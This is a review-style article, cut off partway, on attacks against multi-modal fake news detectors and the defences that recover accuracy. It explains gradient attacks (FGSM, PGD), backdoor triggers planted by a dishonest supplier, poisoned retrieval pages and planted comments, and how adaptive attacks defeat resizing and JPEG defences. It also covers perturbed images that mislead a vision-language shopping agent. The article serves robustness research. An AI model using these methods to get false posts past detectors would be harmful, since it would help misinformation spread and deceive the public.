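# Defending multi-modal fake news detectors against attack: what defences restore and where they fail

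## What is a multi-modal fake news detector, and how is its robustness measured?

A multi-modal fake news detector is a program that labels a social media post real or fake using two or more kinds of input, called modalities. These are usually text and image, though Cai, Qiu and colleagues also count video and audio in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2026). Combining modalities helps because a post can mislead even when nothing is wrong with its text or image alone, as when a genuine photograph of an old flood appears with a plausible caption about today's flood.

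All classifiers make mistakes, including fake news detectors, but someone who wants a false post to go undetected can also cause a mistake by swapping a few words or changing pixel values by amounts too small to see. Robustness is how much of its accuracy a detector keeps when people do this.

### From a post to a probability

In an invented example, a post shows a crocodile in brown water beside a platform, with the caption "Crocodile in the flooded metro this morning". EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Network), which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) built from simple parts, is a good detector for showing how such a post is processed.

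The text encoder turns the caption into a list of numbers. EANN replaces each word with 32 numbers, then slides small filters along the caption, covering one to four words at a time. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter. Twenty filters at each of the four widths give 80 numbers, which another layer reduces to 32.

The photograph goes to the image encoder, which in EANN is VGG-19, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-19 turns the picture into 4,096 numbers, and another layer condenses these to 32 as well.

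The detector then combines the two lists, a step called fusion. EANN joins them end to end into one list of 64 numbers. A small classifier converts this list into a probability that the post is fake, such as 0.83 for the crocodile post. With a cut-off of 0.5, that post is labelled "fake". The classifier receives nothing else about the post, so an attacker who can shift the 64 numbers far enough can change the label.

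Attack research has concentrated on five detectors from 2017 to 2020. All five use VGG-19 for images, according to Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, who attacked every one of them. They differ in how they handle text and in what else they learn during training:

- Att-RNN, from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Fusion with Recurrent Neural Networks for Rumor Detection on Microblogs*, reads the words in order with an LSTM, a network that carries a memory along a sequence. The LSTM's output then sets how much weight the image features get, a technique known as attention.
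- EANN adds a component that tries to guess which news event a post is about. Its purpose comes up below.
- MVAE, from Khattar, Goud and colleagues (2019), in *MVAE*, compresses text and image into one shared representation and trains a decoder to rebuild both from it.
- SpotFake, by Singhal, Shah and colleagues (2019), joins VGG-19 to BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, and has no side task at all. Its designers objected that detectors with a side task lose about 10% of their performance, on average, without it.
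- BDANN, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BDANN*, also pairs BERT with VGG-19, and adds a domain classifier inspired by EANN's event component.

These detectors share an image encoder, VGG-19, that anyone can download, so an attacker who knows nothing else about a detector can still get a copy of the part that processes images.

Later detectors use different encoders. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its matching caption produce similar lists of numbers. A detector can therefore use CLIP to measure how well a caption fits a photograph, which it can't do by directly comparing the outputs of EANN's two encoders. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity to strengthen or weaken the fused features. Zhou, Ying and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy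 on the Weibo dataset, against 82.7% for EANN, but they picked the training round that did best on the test set, which somewhat inflates their figure. *MM-FusionNet* (2025) keeps a CLIP image encoder and encodes the text with a full language model, such as Mistral-7B.

SigLIP is a newer model of the same family. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, compared five image encoders and five text encoders under otherwise equal conditions. SigLIP ranked first among the image encoders and CLIP second. Changing the image encoder moved their main score by about 7.5 points on average, compared with 2 points for the text encoder. They also compared three kinds of fusion: early fusion, which joins the encoders' lists, as EANN does; mid fusion, which joins the scores of two separate classifiers, one per modality; and late fusion, which joins the two classifiers'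 probabilities. Early fusion scored highest, by a little under two points.

Other detectors give the whole post to a large vision-language model (LVLM), a general model that reads images and text and answers in text. Ai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradigm Shift*, sort these detectors by whether the designers leave the model frozen, tune it on fake news, or have it reason through the evidence in steps. SNIFFER, for example, is a tuned model that also explains its verdicts. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026) describes a detector in which the model Qwen3-MAX reads the caption and photograph together and summarises the story they tell. LVLM detectors can also use outside evidence. In the scheme Ai and colleagues describe, a retriever picks the few snippets most similar to the claim from an external source and gives them to the model along with the post.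 For the crocodile example, these snippets might come from local news reports about the metro.

### The two datasets

Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on two public datasets, Twitter and Weibo. How each dataset was created affects how to interpret accuracy on it.

The Twitter dataset comes from a 2015 competition described in *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2015* (Boididou, Andreadou and colleagues, 2015). A tweet counts as fake if its image or video does not represent the event the tweet refers to, and as real if it does. The organisers left out tweets that shared a misleading picture to debunk or joke about it. To label the rest, they first sorted pictures into fake and real by checking articles and blogs, then collected tweets that carried those pictures or near-copies of them, and finished with a manual check. Each tweet therefore gets its label from its picture, and hundreds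 of tweets can share one picture.

The development part, which researchers use for training, holds 5,008 real and 7,032 fake tweets about 11 events, with only 361 distinct images. Hurricane Sandy accounts for 10,223 of these tweets, or 85%. The test part has 1,217 real and 2,564 fake tweets. Later papers give somewhat different counts. Wang and colleagues, who dropped tweets without text or without an image, list 7,898 fake and 6,026 real tweets with 514 images across both parts. Zhou and colleagues refused to use the dataset because so few images and one dominant event make it easy for a model to memorise the data.

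The other dataset, which Jin and colleagues introduced with Att-RNN, comes from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. It is better balanced, with 4,749 fake posts, 4,779 real ones and 9,528 images. The fake posts date from 2012 to 2016 and come from Weibo's own rumour-debunking system, in which users report suspicious posts and a committee of trusted users examines them. The real posts come from authoritative outlets such as the Xinhua News Agency. The collection is cleaner, but a detector could gain accuracy just by recognising how a news agency writes.

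Wang and colleagues split both datasets so that no event appears in both the training and test data. For Twitter, they used the competition's own split. For Weibo, they grouped posts into events automatically and then split them 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets. Without this separation, test accuracy can be misleading. Boididou et al. (2017) point to an early detector that scored very high on Hurricane Sandy tweets after training on other Hurricane Sandy tweets, but its accuracy overstated how well it would do on other events.

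### New events and hostile posts are different problems

An event-separated test measures generalisation: how well a detector does on honest data unlike its training data. EANN's extra component, the event discriminator, exists for this purpose. It tries to tell from the 64 fused numbers which event a post belongs to, while the encoders train to make it fail. In symbols, the encoders minimise

L_d − λL_e,

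where L_d is the error on real versus fake, L_e is the discriminator's error on the event, and λ sets the balance between them (Wang and colleagues use 1). For the crocodile post, the name of the metro station would give the event away and would be no help with next year's flood, so training pushes such features out. The discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter and from 79.5% to 82.7% on Weibo.

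The "adversarial" in EANN's name refers to this contest between two parts of one network, and no posts are tampered with. In security research, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make the model get it wrong, and adversarial training means training on such examples with their correct labels. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) uses the term in the security sense, for a method that makes multi-modal models less sensitive to hostile changes, especially in the modality where they are most vulnerable.

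A detector can have one of these strengths without the other. Sharma and Patil trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, with no attacker involved. On the main measure, these detectors scored 8 to 36 points lower than detectors trained on the target benchmark. EANN is trained to handle new events, but its training includes no tampered posts, and Chen and colleagues found that altered images greatly reduced its accuracy, as they did for the other four detectors.

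### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

The most obvious attacker is the person who posts, whom Chen and colleagues call the malicious user. This person can alter the caption, the photograph or both after the detector has been trained.

Their malicious developer acts earlier, during training. Many organisations outsource part of this work, and a dishonest supplier can poison the training data or alter the model's weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the triggers were a few bright pixels in an image or a meaningless token such as "cf" at the end of a text. The detector works normally on posts without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary validation data will not expose the backdoor. The supplier can also collude with a poster, who adds the trigger to the posts that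 need to get past the detector.

An attacker can target a detector that looks up evidence without changing the post or the model. They publish a false page where the retriever is likely to find it, such as a fake local news report confirming the crocodile. Similarly, they can target detectors that read the replies under a post by planting comments. *CogniDir* (2025) treats rewriting an article and planting comments beneath it as separate attack surfaces, because rewriting requires control of the publisher's text, while commenting requires only an open comment box. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that a multi-modal model inherits the vulnerabilities of every modality it accepts.

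Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack they have the model's full structure and parameters. In a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and see what comes out. A standard white-box attack on images is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

I′ = I + ε · sign(∇J).

Here I is the original image, J is the detector's error on it, and the gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the error. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and keeps the total change within a limit called the perturbation budget, also written ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change each one by up to a tenth of that range. Chen and colleagues used budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

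Once a defence is in place, it also matters whether the attacker accounts for it. Suppose a platform shrinks every photograph before classifying it. In a static attack, the attacker computes pixel changes against the undefended detector and hopes they still work after shrinking. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and computes changes against the detector and the shrinking step together. An attack can be both white-box and static if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector but ignores the defence. Chen and colleagues used image attacks of this kind to test their resizing defence, and they ran no adaptive attack on any defence.

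### Three accuracies and one ratio

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered posts that a detector labels correctly. Attacked accuracy is the same share on attacked posts with no defence in place, and defended accuracy is the share on attacked posts with the defence switched on. The recovery share relates the three:

recovery share = (defended − attacked) ÷ (clean − attacked).

Suppose a detector scores 80% on clean posts and 30% under attack, and a defence raises the score under attack to 65%. The attack removed 50 percentage points and the defence restored 35 of them, so the recovery share is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%.

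That 70% means little unless we know which attack was used. A defence might recover 70% of the lost accuracy against a static attack but only 10% once the attacker adapts. The attack's budget matters just as much. Suppose a weaker attack lowers the same hypothetical detector's accuracy from 80% to 76%, and a defence raises it to 79%. The defence has now recovered 75% of the loss, a higher share than before, but only three percentage points of accuracy. The share is also unstable when the drop is this small. In a test of 1,000 posts, ten more or fewer correct classifications with the defence in place would change it by 25 percentage points.

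The formula also leaves out the defence's effect on unaltered posts. If the defence in the first example lowers accuracy on those posts from 80% to 70%, the recovery share is still 70%, because "clean" in the formula refers to the undefended detector. But if only one post in a hundred is an attack, switching the defence on lowers overall accuracy from 79.5% to just under 70%. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the attacked posts would do.

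Finally, when an attack pushes accuracy below chance, even a useless defence appears to restore some of it. If half the test posts are fake, labelling them by coin toss is right 50% of the time. Replacing the detector in the first example with a coin toss would therefore give a recovery share of 40%.

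## How much accuracy do attacks remove, and is the image or the text the weak point?

Attacks on images have removed far more accuracy than attacks on text. In June 2022 Chen and colleagues published the first broad attack test on multi-modal fake news detectors, covering the five older detectors described above. All five scored above 70% on unaltered posts. Altering the images of 1,000 posts cut accuracy to about 30%, while altering the texts of 1,000 posts lowered it by less than ten percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the datasets and the choice of attacks, so it may not hold for other detectors.

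### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), I′ = I + ε · sign(∇J), moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the detector's error J. Using only the sign of the gradient does the most damage a fixed limit allows. For a small change η, the error is roughly

J(I + η) ≈ J(I) + Σ ηᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. If no ηᵢ may be larger than ε, the sum is greatest when every ηᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. The sum then comes to ε Σ|gᵢ|. The five detectors take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. Each value adds a little to the sum, so a change that is tiny at every pixel can still raise the error a lot.

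This approximation is only good close to the original image, so projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step:

Iₜ₊₁ = Π(Iₜ + α · sign(∇J(Iₜ))).

The step size is α, and the projection Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original. Chen and colleagues started from a random change and ran 50 steps.

Text attacks substitute characters or words, because an attacker can't change a word by 1%. On the Twitter data, Chen and colleagues ran two character-substitution attacks, one without access to the detector's internals and one with full access that could change at most 10% of the characters in a text. On Weibo, they used a search that replaced one or more words or characters at a time.

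### What happened to the five detectors

Chen and colleagues altered one input at a time, pairing each altered image with its original text and each altered text with its original image. Their image budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 are about 2.5, 13 and 25 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255 per pixel value. Accuracy was almost the same at all three, so the smallest budget already caused nearly all the loss. They describe the changes as invisible, which is believable for two or three grey levels, but a change of 25 levels at every pixel usually shows up as grain.

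The altered texts stayed readable, but a person could easily see the tampering. EANN and MVAE were sensitive to text attacks, while Att-RNN, BDANN and SpotFake were barely affected.

Chen and colleagues give figures for the damage from image attacks that don't agree exactly. They put accuracy under attack near 40% in the introduction and at about 30% in the results section. Elsewhere they give the reduction as "up to 60%" and as "more than 30%". Some of the disagreement may come from mixing percentages with percentage points. A fall from 75% to 30%, for example, is a loss of 45 points, or 60% of the original accuracy. On any of these readings, the image attacks remove about 30 points of accuracy or more.

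An accuracy of 30% is worse than guessing. If half the posts are fake, a detector that had stopped working should score about 50%, so a score of 30% means that the attack has pushed its answers in the wrong direction.

The comparison changes when the classes are unequal. Most tweets in the competition's Twitter test data are fake, so a detector that called every tweet real would score 32%. An accuracy near 30% on such data could therefore come from a detector that labels nearly every post real, which is what a publisher of fake news wants, or from one that gets both kinds of post wrong. We can't tell which from accuracy alone.

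The Twitter result also rests on fewer than 1,000 independent cases, because the dataset has so few distinct images that many of the altered posts must share one.

Attacking both the image and the text does more damage than attacking either one alone. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fake post that MVAE still detected when they either put a patch on its image or replaced one word in its text, but labelled real when they did both. Across the Twitter data, the detectors also did worse when FGSM altered the image and character substitution altered the text of the same post than when only one was attacked.

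*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated political video, uses two terms that help explain this. The margin is the distance between an input's score and the threshold at which the label changes. The reach is the farthest an attack can move that score. An input keeps its label as long as its margin is larger than the attack's reach. Suppose a fake post has a margin of 2, an image attack has a reach of 1.5, and a text attack has a reach of 0.8. Each attack fails alone, but if the detector adds the image and text contributions, the two attacks together have a reach of 2.3 and the post passes as real.

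### Why the image does more damage

Consider a simplified detector whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers from its two encoders:

s = w_I · R_I + w_T · R_T + b.

R_I and R_T are the image and text numbers, w_I and w_T are their weights, and b is a constant. An image attack that changes R_I by ΔR_I moves the score by w_I · ΔR_I. The same ΔR_I does more harm to a detector that relies on images, because its image weights are large. The size of ΔR_I depends on how far a small change in pixels moves the image encoder's output.

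Chen and colleagues tested for this reliance by swapping texts and images between real and fake posts about the same event. Swapping the texts made little difference, but swapping the images had a large effect, especially on fake posts. When a fake text appeared with an image from a real post, accuracy was 6.44%. In the earlier crocodile example, the detector would nearly always call the post real if the caption were kept and the image replaced with a genuine photograph of the flooded metro.

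The Twitter dataset itself favours that answer because each tweet's label comes from its picture, so a detector that relies on the picture has learned the labelling rule correctly. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) identified an image-side bias in this dataset. The dataset's 2016 edition has 16,440 training tweets that share 410 images, mainly manipulated or digitally created.

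Other datasets favour detectors that rely on text. On COSMOS, a benchmark of 1,700 image-caption pairs, text-only methods can beat methods that use both inputs. When Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 200 COSMOS pairs, 41% combined a false claim with an only loosely related picture. In 300 posts from Fakeddit, a dataset collected from Reddit, roughly 41% had manipulated images. A detector trained on COSMOS-like data gains much less from relying on images than one trained on the Twitter dataset.

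Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, argue that training on a benchmark biased toward one modality can leave a detector vulnerable to attacks on that modality alone. They offer this as a reason to measure bias, and don't support it with attacks of their own. One of their measures works on individual posts. It uses an image-only detector, a text-only detector and a combined one, and gives each a value V: the number of inputs it used if its label is correct, and 0 otherwise. The image's contribution is

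φ_image = ½[V(image) + V(both) − V(text)],

and the text's contribution has the same form with image and text exchanged. Suppose the image-only and combined detectors are right about a post and the text-only detector is wrong. The image then gets ½(1 + 2 − 0) = 1.5 and the text gets ½(0 + 2 − 1) = 0.5, so the post counts as image-biased. The answers depend on which detectors one uses, as Lin and colleagues themselves found, so this is a rough guide at best.

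Detectors that rely on images also rely on their style. When Chen and colleagues turned photographs of people in fake posts into cartoons, BDANN's accuracy was 36.30%. The attack required no gradient and no knowledge of the detector. However, the conversion also reduced the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, so some of the loss may come from missing detail. Style can also mislead detectors about real posts. *From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (2026) describes a detector of fake news videos that flagged many real TikTok news clips as manipulated, because filters, jump cuts and sensational text overlays triggered its checks for odd textures and sensationalism.

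### What happens when the image is missing

Sharma and Patil (September 2026) provide the broadest evidence on how much detectors rely on the image and the text. They built 675 detectors by combining their encoders and kinds of fusion with three classifiers on three datasets, then withheld the image or the text at test time. Their main score, macro-precision, is the share of posts given a label for which that label was correct, averaged over the labels.

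| Dataset | Points lost without the image | Points lost without the text |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews (AI-generated news) | 21.68 | 6.48 |
| MMFakeBench (mixed sources) | 9.62 | 6.61 |
| VLDBench (articles with images) | 8.96 | 1.39 |
| All 675 comparisons | 13.42 | 4.83 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 16.93 points without the image and 5.78 without the text. Removing the image reduced macro-precision more than removing the text did in 76.3% of the comparisons, but there were many exceptions. On MMFakeBench, for instance, detectors that used late fusion and logistic regression lost an average of 15.5 points without the text and 6.3 without the image.

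Sharma and Patil removed inputs but ran no attacks. Removal shows how much a detector needs an input, which corresponds roughly to the weight w_I in the sum above, but not how far an attacker can move the encoder's output. A detector with no image falls back on the text, while an attacked image adds false evidence that can outweigh a text the detector would otherwise have judged correctly. On MiRAGeNews, detectors without images still had average accuracies between 55% and 66%, depending on the fusion and classifier. Chen and colleagues' detectors did far worse under attack, although on different data.

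Removing an input can also exaggerate the danger of attacks on it. The detectors in *CivicBench* take only video as input, so they all rely on it completely. Yet Cakiroglu and colleagues found that the size of the pixel changes needed to break them varied widely. The median was 0.08 grey levels for one detector, which is less than the smallest change a stored pixel can have, and between 5.3 and 8.4 levels for detectors that used an image encoder trained to resist attacks. They conclude that how easily an attack through the input succeeds depends mainly on the encoder. A detector could therefore rely heavily on images and still be hard to attack through them.

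### Was the comparison between image and text fair?

The image attacks in the 2022 test used the gradient of every pixel value. The text attacks substituted characters or words, and one of them had no access to the detector's internals. Changing 10% of a caption's characters can't be compared directly with shifting pixel values by a tenth of their range, so it's hard to say whether the text was robust or the attacks on it were weak.

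*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, though for hateful memes and not fake news. It tests FGSM and PGD attacks on the image and text inputs of a classifier built on CLIP. Without an attack, the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of the hateful memes it finds with how many of the memes it flags are hateful, was 75.0. PGD on the image reduced it to 62.34, PGD on the text to 62.29, and PGD on both to 61.12. With FGSM, attacking the text lowered the score slightly more than attacking the image (to 63.55 against 64.00). The paper concludes that CLIP's image side is consistently the weaker one, but the image and text attacks produced practically the same scores.

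Rashid and Rivas published a journal version in 2026 that added a second dataset, on suspicious car parts. They again named images as the main vulnerability, with the most severe and unstable losses. A gradient attack on text presumably changes the numbers that represent the words, and there may be no real sentence that produces them, so someone writing an actual caption might achieve less.

The image is clearly the weak point of the five older detectors on Twitter and Weibo, at least against the kind of attacks Chen and colleagues used. There is much less reason to think this is true of detectors in general. A detector trained on posts whose false content is mostly in the text could well be more vulnerable to attacks on the text.

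### The oldest detector held up better

Att-RNN, the first of the five detectors, is slightly less accurate than the others on clean posts but lost less accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism. In the simplified sum, attention would make w_I depend on the text, which an image attack does not change.

That explanation is plausible, but the detectors differ in other ways too. Sharma and Patil note that Att-RNN was designed to use social context as well as text and images. If the attacked version did, it had a third source of information that neither attack touched. Attacking Att-RNN with its attention mechanism switched off would help separate these explanations.

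*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, also found that high performance on unaltered images does not imply greater robustness. In *CivicBench*, for example, Cakiroglu and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of real clips. Before any attack, a simple classifier on top of CLIP caught 36.4% of the generated clips, close to the 39.4% caught by a similar detector with a CLIP encoder trained on attacked images. After an attack of two grey levels, the first caught none and the second still caught up to 28.9%.

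### Newer detectors

Few attack results from 2025 and 2026 concern CLIP-based detectors of text-and-image fake news. Most of the recent work is on detectors of AI-generated pictures and video. These detectors have no caption to use as evidence, so their accuracy losses don't estimate those of a multi-modal detector. The losses do show how fragile the newer image encoders can be.

The simple CLIP classifier in *CivicBench* missed every generated clip that Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked at a budget of one grey level, less than half the smallest budget in the 2022 test. It also flagged as fake every real clip they attacked at that budget. Attacks on real footage also matter for news, because someone could use them to get an honest report removed. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports similar failures in five detectors of AI-generated images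 after PGD at eight grey levels, including the CLIP-based C2P-CLIP, which misclassified nearly all samples.

Many detectors share CLIP, which was also the problem with VGG-19. In *RAID*, images altered to fool one CLIP-based detector also fooled the other CLIP-based detectors at least 77.6% of the time. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a detector without access to it, by using another one built on the same encoder.

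The video detector in *CAM-VFD* (2026) seems to do much better. It combines an appearance stream with two others, based on the video model VideoMAE and the depth-estimation model MiDaS. Its accuracy on one subset of the GenVidBench benchmark was 99.74%. PGD at eight grey levels lowered this to 79.43% when it altered only the appearance stream, and to 77.68% when it altered all three. *CAM-VFD* attributes the robustness to the streams that the first attack left alone, but attacking those too should then have lowered accuracy by much more than another 1.75 points.

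A weak attack could also explain the result. The PGD attack on CAM-VFD used 20 steps, while Cakiroglu and colleagues used 100 and also ran a stronger variant that restarts five times. On GenVidBench, their simple CLIP classifier detected 98.9% of generated clips before the attack and none when pixels were changed by up to two grey levels. CAM-VFD may be more robust than that classifier, but measuring the difference would require testing it against the same attacks.

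## Does altering the image before classification remove an attack?

Altering an image before classification often defeats an attack if the attacker did not plan for the alteration. It protects much less when the attacker did, and a simple alteration such as resizing may then give no protection. Of the results below, only Chen and colleagues' resizing test comes from multi-modal fake news detectors. The rest come from image classifiers and general vision-language models.

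### Resizing

Chen and colleagues shrank attacked images from about 400 × 600 pixels to 224 × 224 before testing the five detectors on them. At an attack budget of ε = 0.1, this raised accuracy by more than 30 points, and results were similar at smaller budgets. The attack had lowered accuracy to about 30%, so a 30-point gain would bring it to about 60%. For a detector with a clean accuracy of 75%, that is a recovery share of two thirds. But guessing gives 50% accuracy on balanced data, so the first 20 points of the gain would only bring the detector back to chance.

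Shrinking a 400 × 600 image (240,000 pixels) to 224 × 224 (50,176 pixels) averages almost five old pixels into each new one. FGSM raises some of those five by ε and lowers others, so the changes partly cancel. If the directions were random, the typical change left after averaging n pixels would be ε/√n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 4.8, that is about 0.046.

That is still more than four times the budget of 0.01, which was enough to do nearly all the damage in the original test, so cancellation alone can't explain the recovery. More likely, the remaining change no longer matches VGG-19's filters, because FGSM picks a direction for each pixel to suit those filters at one position and scale. After resizing, the change is closer to random noise, which does much less harm than a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

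This test's set-up is puzzling because Chen and colleagues also write that all five detectors resize every image to 224 × 224 before passing it to VGG-19, so the undefended detectors would already contain the defence. Perhaps the attacked images skipped the usual resizing in the first test. Or perhaps the attack changed VGG-19's 224 × 224 input directly, and the perturbation went through a resizing step only in the defence test. In that case, the 30% accuracy is for an attacker who can alter the network's input. The detector would resize an uploaded photograph first, so the "defended" accuracy would be a better estimate of what an ordinary static attack does to an ordinary detector.

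On either reading, the attack did not account for the resizing. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.5, and resizing averages them into one. A static attack adds 0.1 to the first and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The average of 0.6 and 0.4 is still 0.5, so resizing removes the attack.

An attacker who knows about the averaging works out how the detector's error J depends on the averaged pixel, z = (p₁ + p₂)/2. By the chain rule,

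∂J/∂p₁ = ∂J/∂p₂ = ½ · ∂J/∂z.

The gradient has the same sign at both pixels, so FGSM moves both in the same direction, say by +0.1. Their average also rises by 0.1, to 0.6, so averaging does not reduce the change. Averaging halves the gradient at each pixel, but this makes no difference because FGSM uses only the sign.

The same method works on a whole photograph. If each pixel in the resized image is the average of its own block of pixels in the original, the attacker can produce any 224 × 224 perturbation within the budget by giving every pixel in a block the same change. This kind of resizing therefore does not hinder an adaptive attacker. In real resizing the blocks can overlap, but the attacker can still compute gradients through it. The target size is also easy to guess, because 224 × 224 is VGG-19's standard input size.

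Chen and colleagues' test shows that perturbations made for one image size are much less effective at another. Resizing therefore helps against careless attackers and against attack images copied from elsewhere. The test did not measure accuracy against an attacker who includes the resizing step when calculating the perturbation.

### Compression and blurring

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the argument about averaging applies to it too. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Q.

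Suppose a pattern has strength 35 and the step size is 16. JPEG stores 32, the nearest multiple. If an attack adds 4, the strength becomes 39, JPEG still stores 32, and the change is gone. If the attack adds 6, the strength becomes 41 and JPEG stores 48, so compression has turned a change of 6 into a change of 16. A change d is certain to vanish when

|d| < Q/2 − |r|,

where r is the distance between the original strength and its stored value. Here that limit is 8 − 3 = 5. Lower JPEG quality means larger steps, which remove more of the attack and more of the picture.

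Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, used this condition to predict how much of a perturbation JPEG would remove. The prediction correlated only weakly with measured accuracy (0.19 and 0.26 on two tasks), so rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect. Their main experiments used a shopping agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent chooses one of five products from a picture of a web page, and the attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 grey levels. People can see a change that large but can still recognise the product.

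Websites often resize and compress images. Lin and colleagues imitated this by shrinking each photograph to half size, compressing it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarging it again. Smooth perturbations made without accounting for this processing fooled the agent on 41 of 60 pages before it and on 2 afterwards. A second set, optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, fooled the agent on 37 pages before the processing and 31 afterwards.

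The same thing happened when JPEG compression was used deliberately as a defence. At quality 60, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who did not know about the compression, and 8.3% once they optimised their attacks to account for it. Attackers also don't need to know the exact quality setting. On a different task, answering questions about photographs that contain text, JPEG at quality 20 gave 66.9% accuracy against attacks optimised for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one attack optimised for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%.

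Lin and colleagues also tried the JPEG and blur settings from PRAC, an earlier study of attacks on shopping agents. Accuracy was 95.0% to 96.7% against PRAC's own attack at 8 grey levels, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the 64-level attack designed to survive web processing. Testing only against PRAC's attack would have missed this failure. Because the second attack was both stronger and designed to survive processing, we can't say how much each difference contributed to the lower accuracy.

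### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion purification is a more elaborate alteration that uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The best-known version is DiffPure, from 2022.

The purifier first mixes the uploaded image x with random noise z:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.

The number α starts at 1 and falls as the noise grows. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a noise schedule and a DiffPure setting that make √α about 0.97 and √(1 − α) about 0.25. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common in diffusion models, a perturbation of four grey levels is about 0.03, so the noise, at 0.25, is roughly eight times as large as the attack.

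The diffusion model then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes a little of it until the image looks clean. Where the noise has hidden the original detail, the model fills in detail typical of the photographs it was trained on. An adversarial pattern is not typical of photographs, so the restored image usually lacks it. This image then goes to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the content of the picture. Randomized smoothing, which has a mathematical guarantee, also adds noise, but it uses many noisy copies of an input and doesn't need to restore the image.

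### What purification costs

Fu and colleagues measured about 2.3 seconds per image for DiffPure and 0.01 seconds for a JPEG-based defence. Even at one second per image, a platform that receives a million images a day would need about 12 graphics processors running continuously. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) describes a test of purification on 335,135 images that a vision-language model searches for evidence. Purification took about 23 hours on four large graphics processors and lowered the system's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70 when there was no attack.

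Because the noise is random, the same image can come out differently each time. Lin and colleagues found that voting over several runs helps. With a vote over 20 runs, one of their purifiers lost 4.0 points of accuracy on unaltered text photographs. At 1.41 seconds per run, 20 runs take about 28 seconds per photograph.

Purification also changes the image a good deal. Fu and colleagues compared purified images with the originals from before the attack. On one set of photographs, their figures for DiffPure correspond to a typical difference of about 16 grey levels per pixel value, although the attack had changed no value by more than 4. Purification damages small details most. On questions about text in photographs, DiffPure lowered the accuracy of the vision-language model LLaVA from 37.1% to 20.9% even without an attack. Some purifiers first shrink the image to 256 × 256, and Lin and colleagues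 found that this step lowered accuracy on such photographs by 35.7 points.

For fake news, the lost detail could matter more than these figures suggest. If someone has pasted the crocodile into the photograph of the flooded metro, the picture may show a hard edge around the animal, or grain that does not match the water. A diffusion model smooths such irregularities because ordinary photographs don't have them, so it may remove the evidence of doctoring along with the attack. It might also cause a genuine photograph to be classified as AI-generated, if the detector searches for traces of diffusion models. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested for these effects. One could do so by purifying posts that haven't been attacked and measuring accuracy separately for those with doctored pictures.

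Purifying only the unimportant parts of an image does not avoid the problem. On Lin and colleagues' shopping pages, purifying just the product photographs reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent's decision depended on those photographs. If a fake news detector's verdict depends on the edge around a crocodile, the attacker and the purifier will both alter that edge.

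### DiffCAP and MultiDAP

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image. DiffCAP, which Fu and colleagues published in its final form in June 2026, adds noise in small steps, and the total amount varies by image. After each step, it runs the noisy image through a CLIP image encoder and computes the cosine similarity between the output and the previous step's output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Once it reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and starts denoising.

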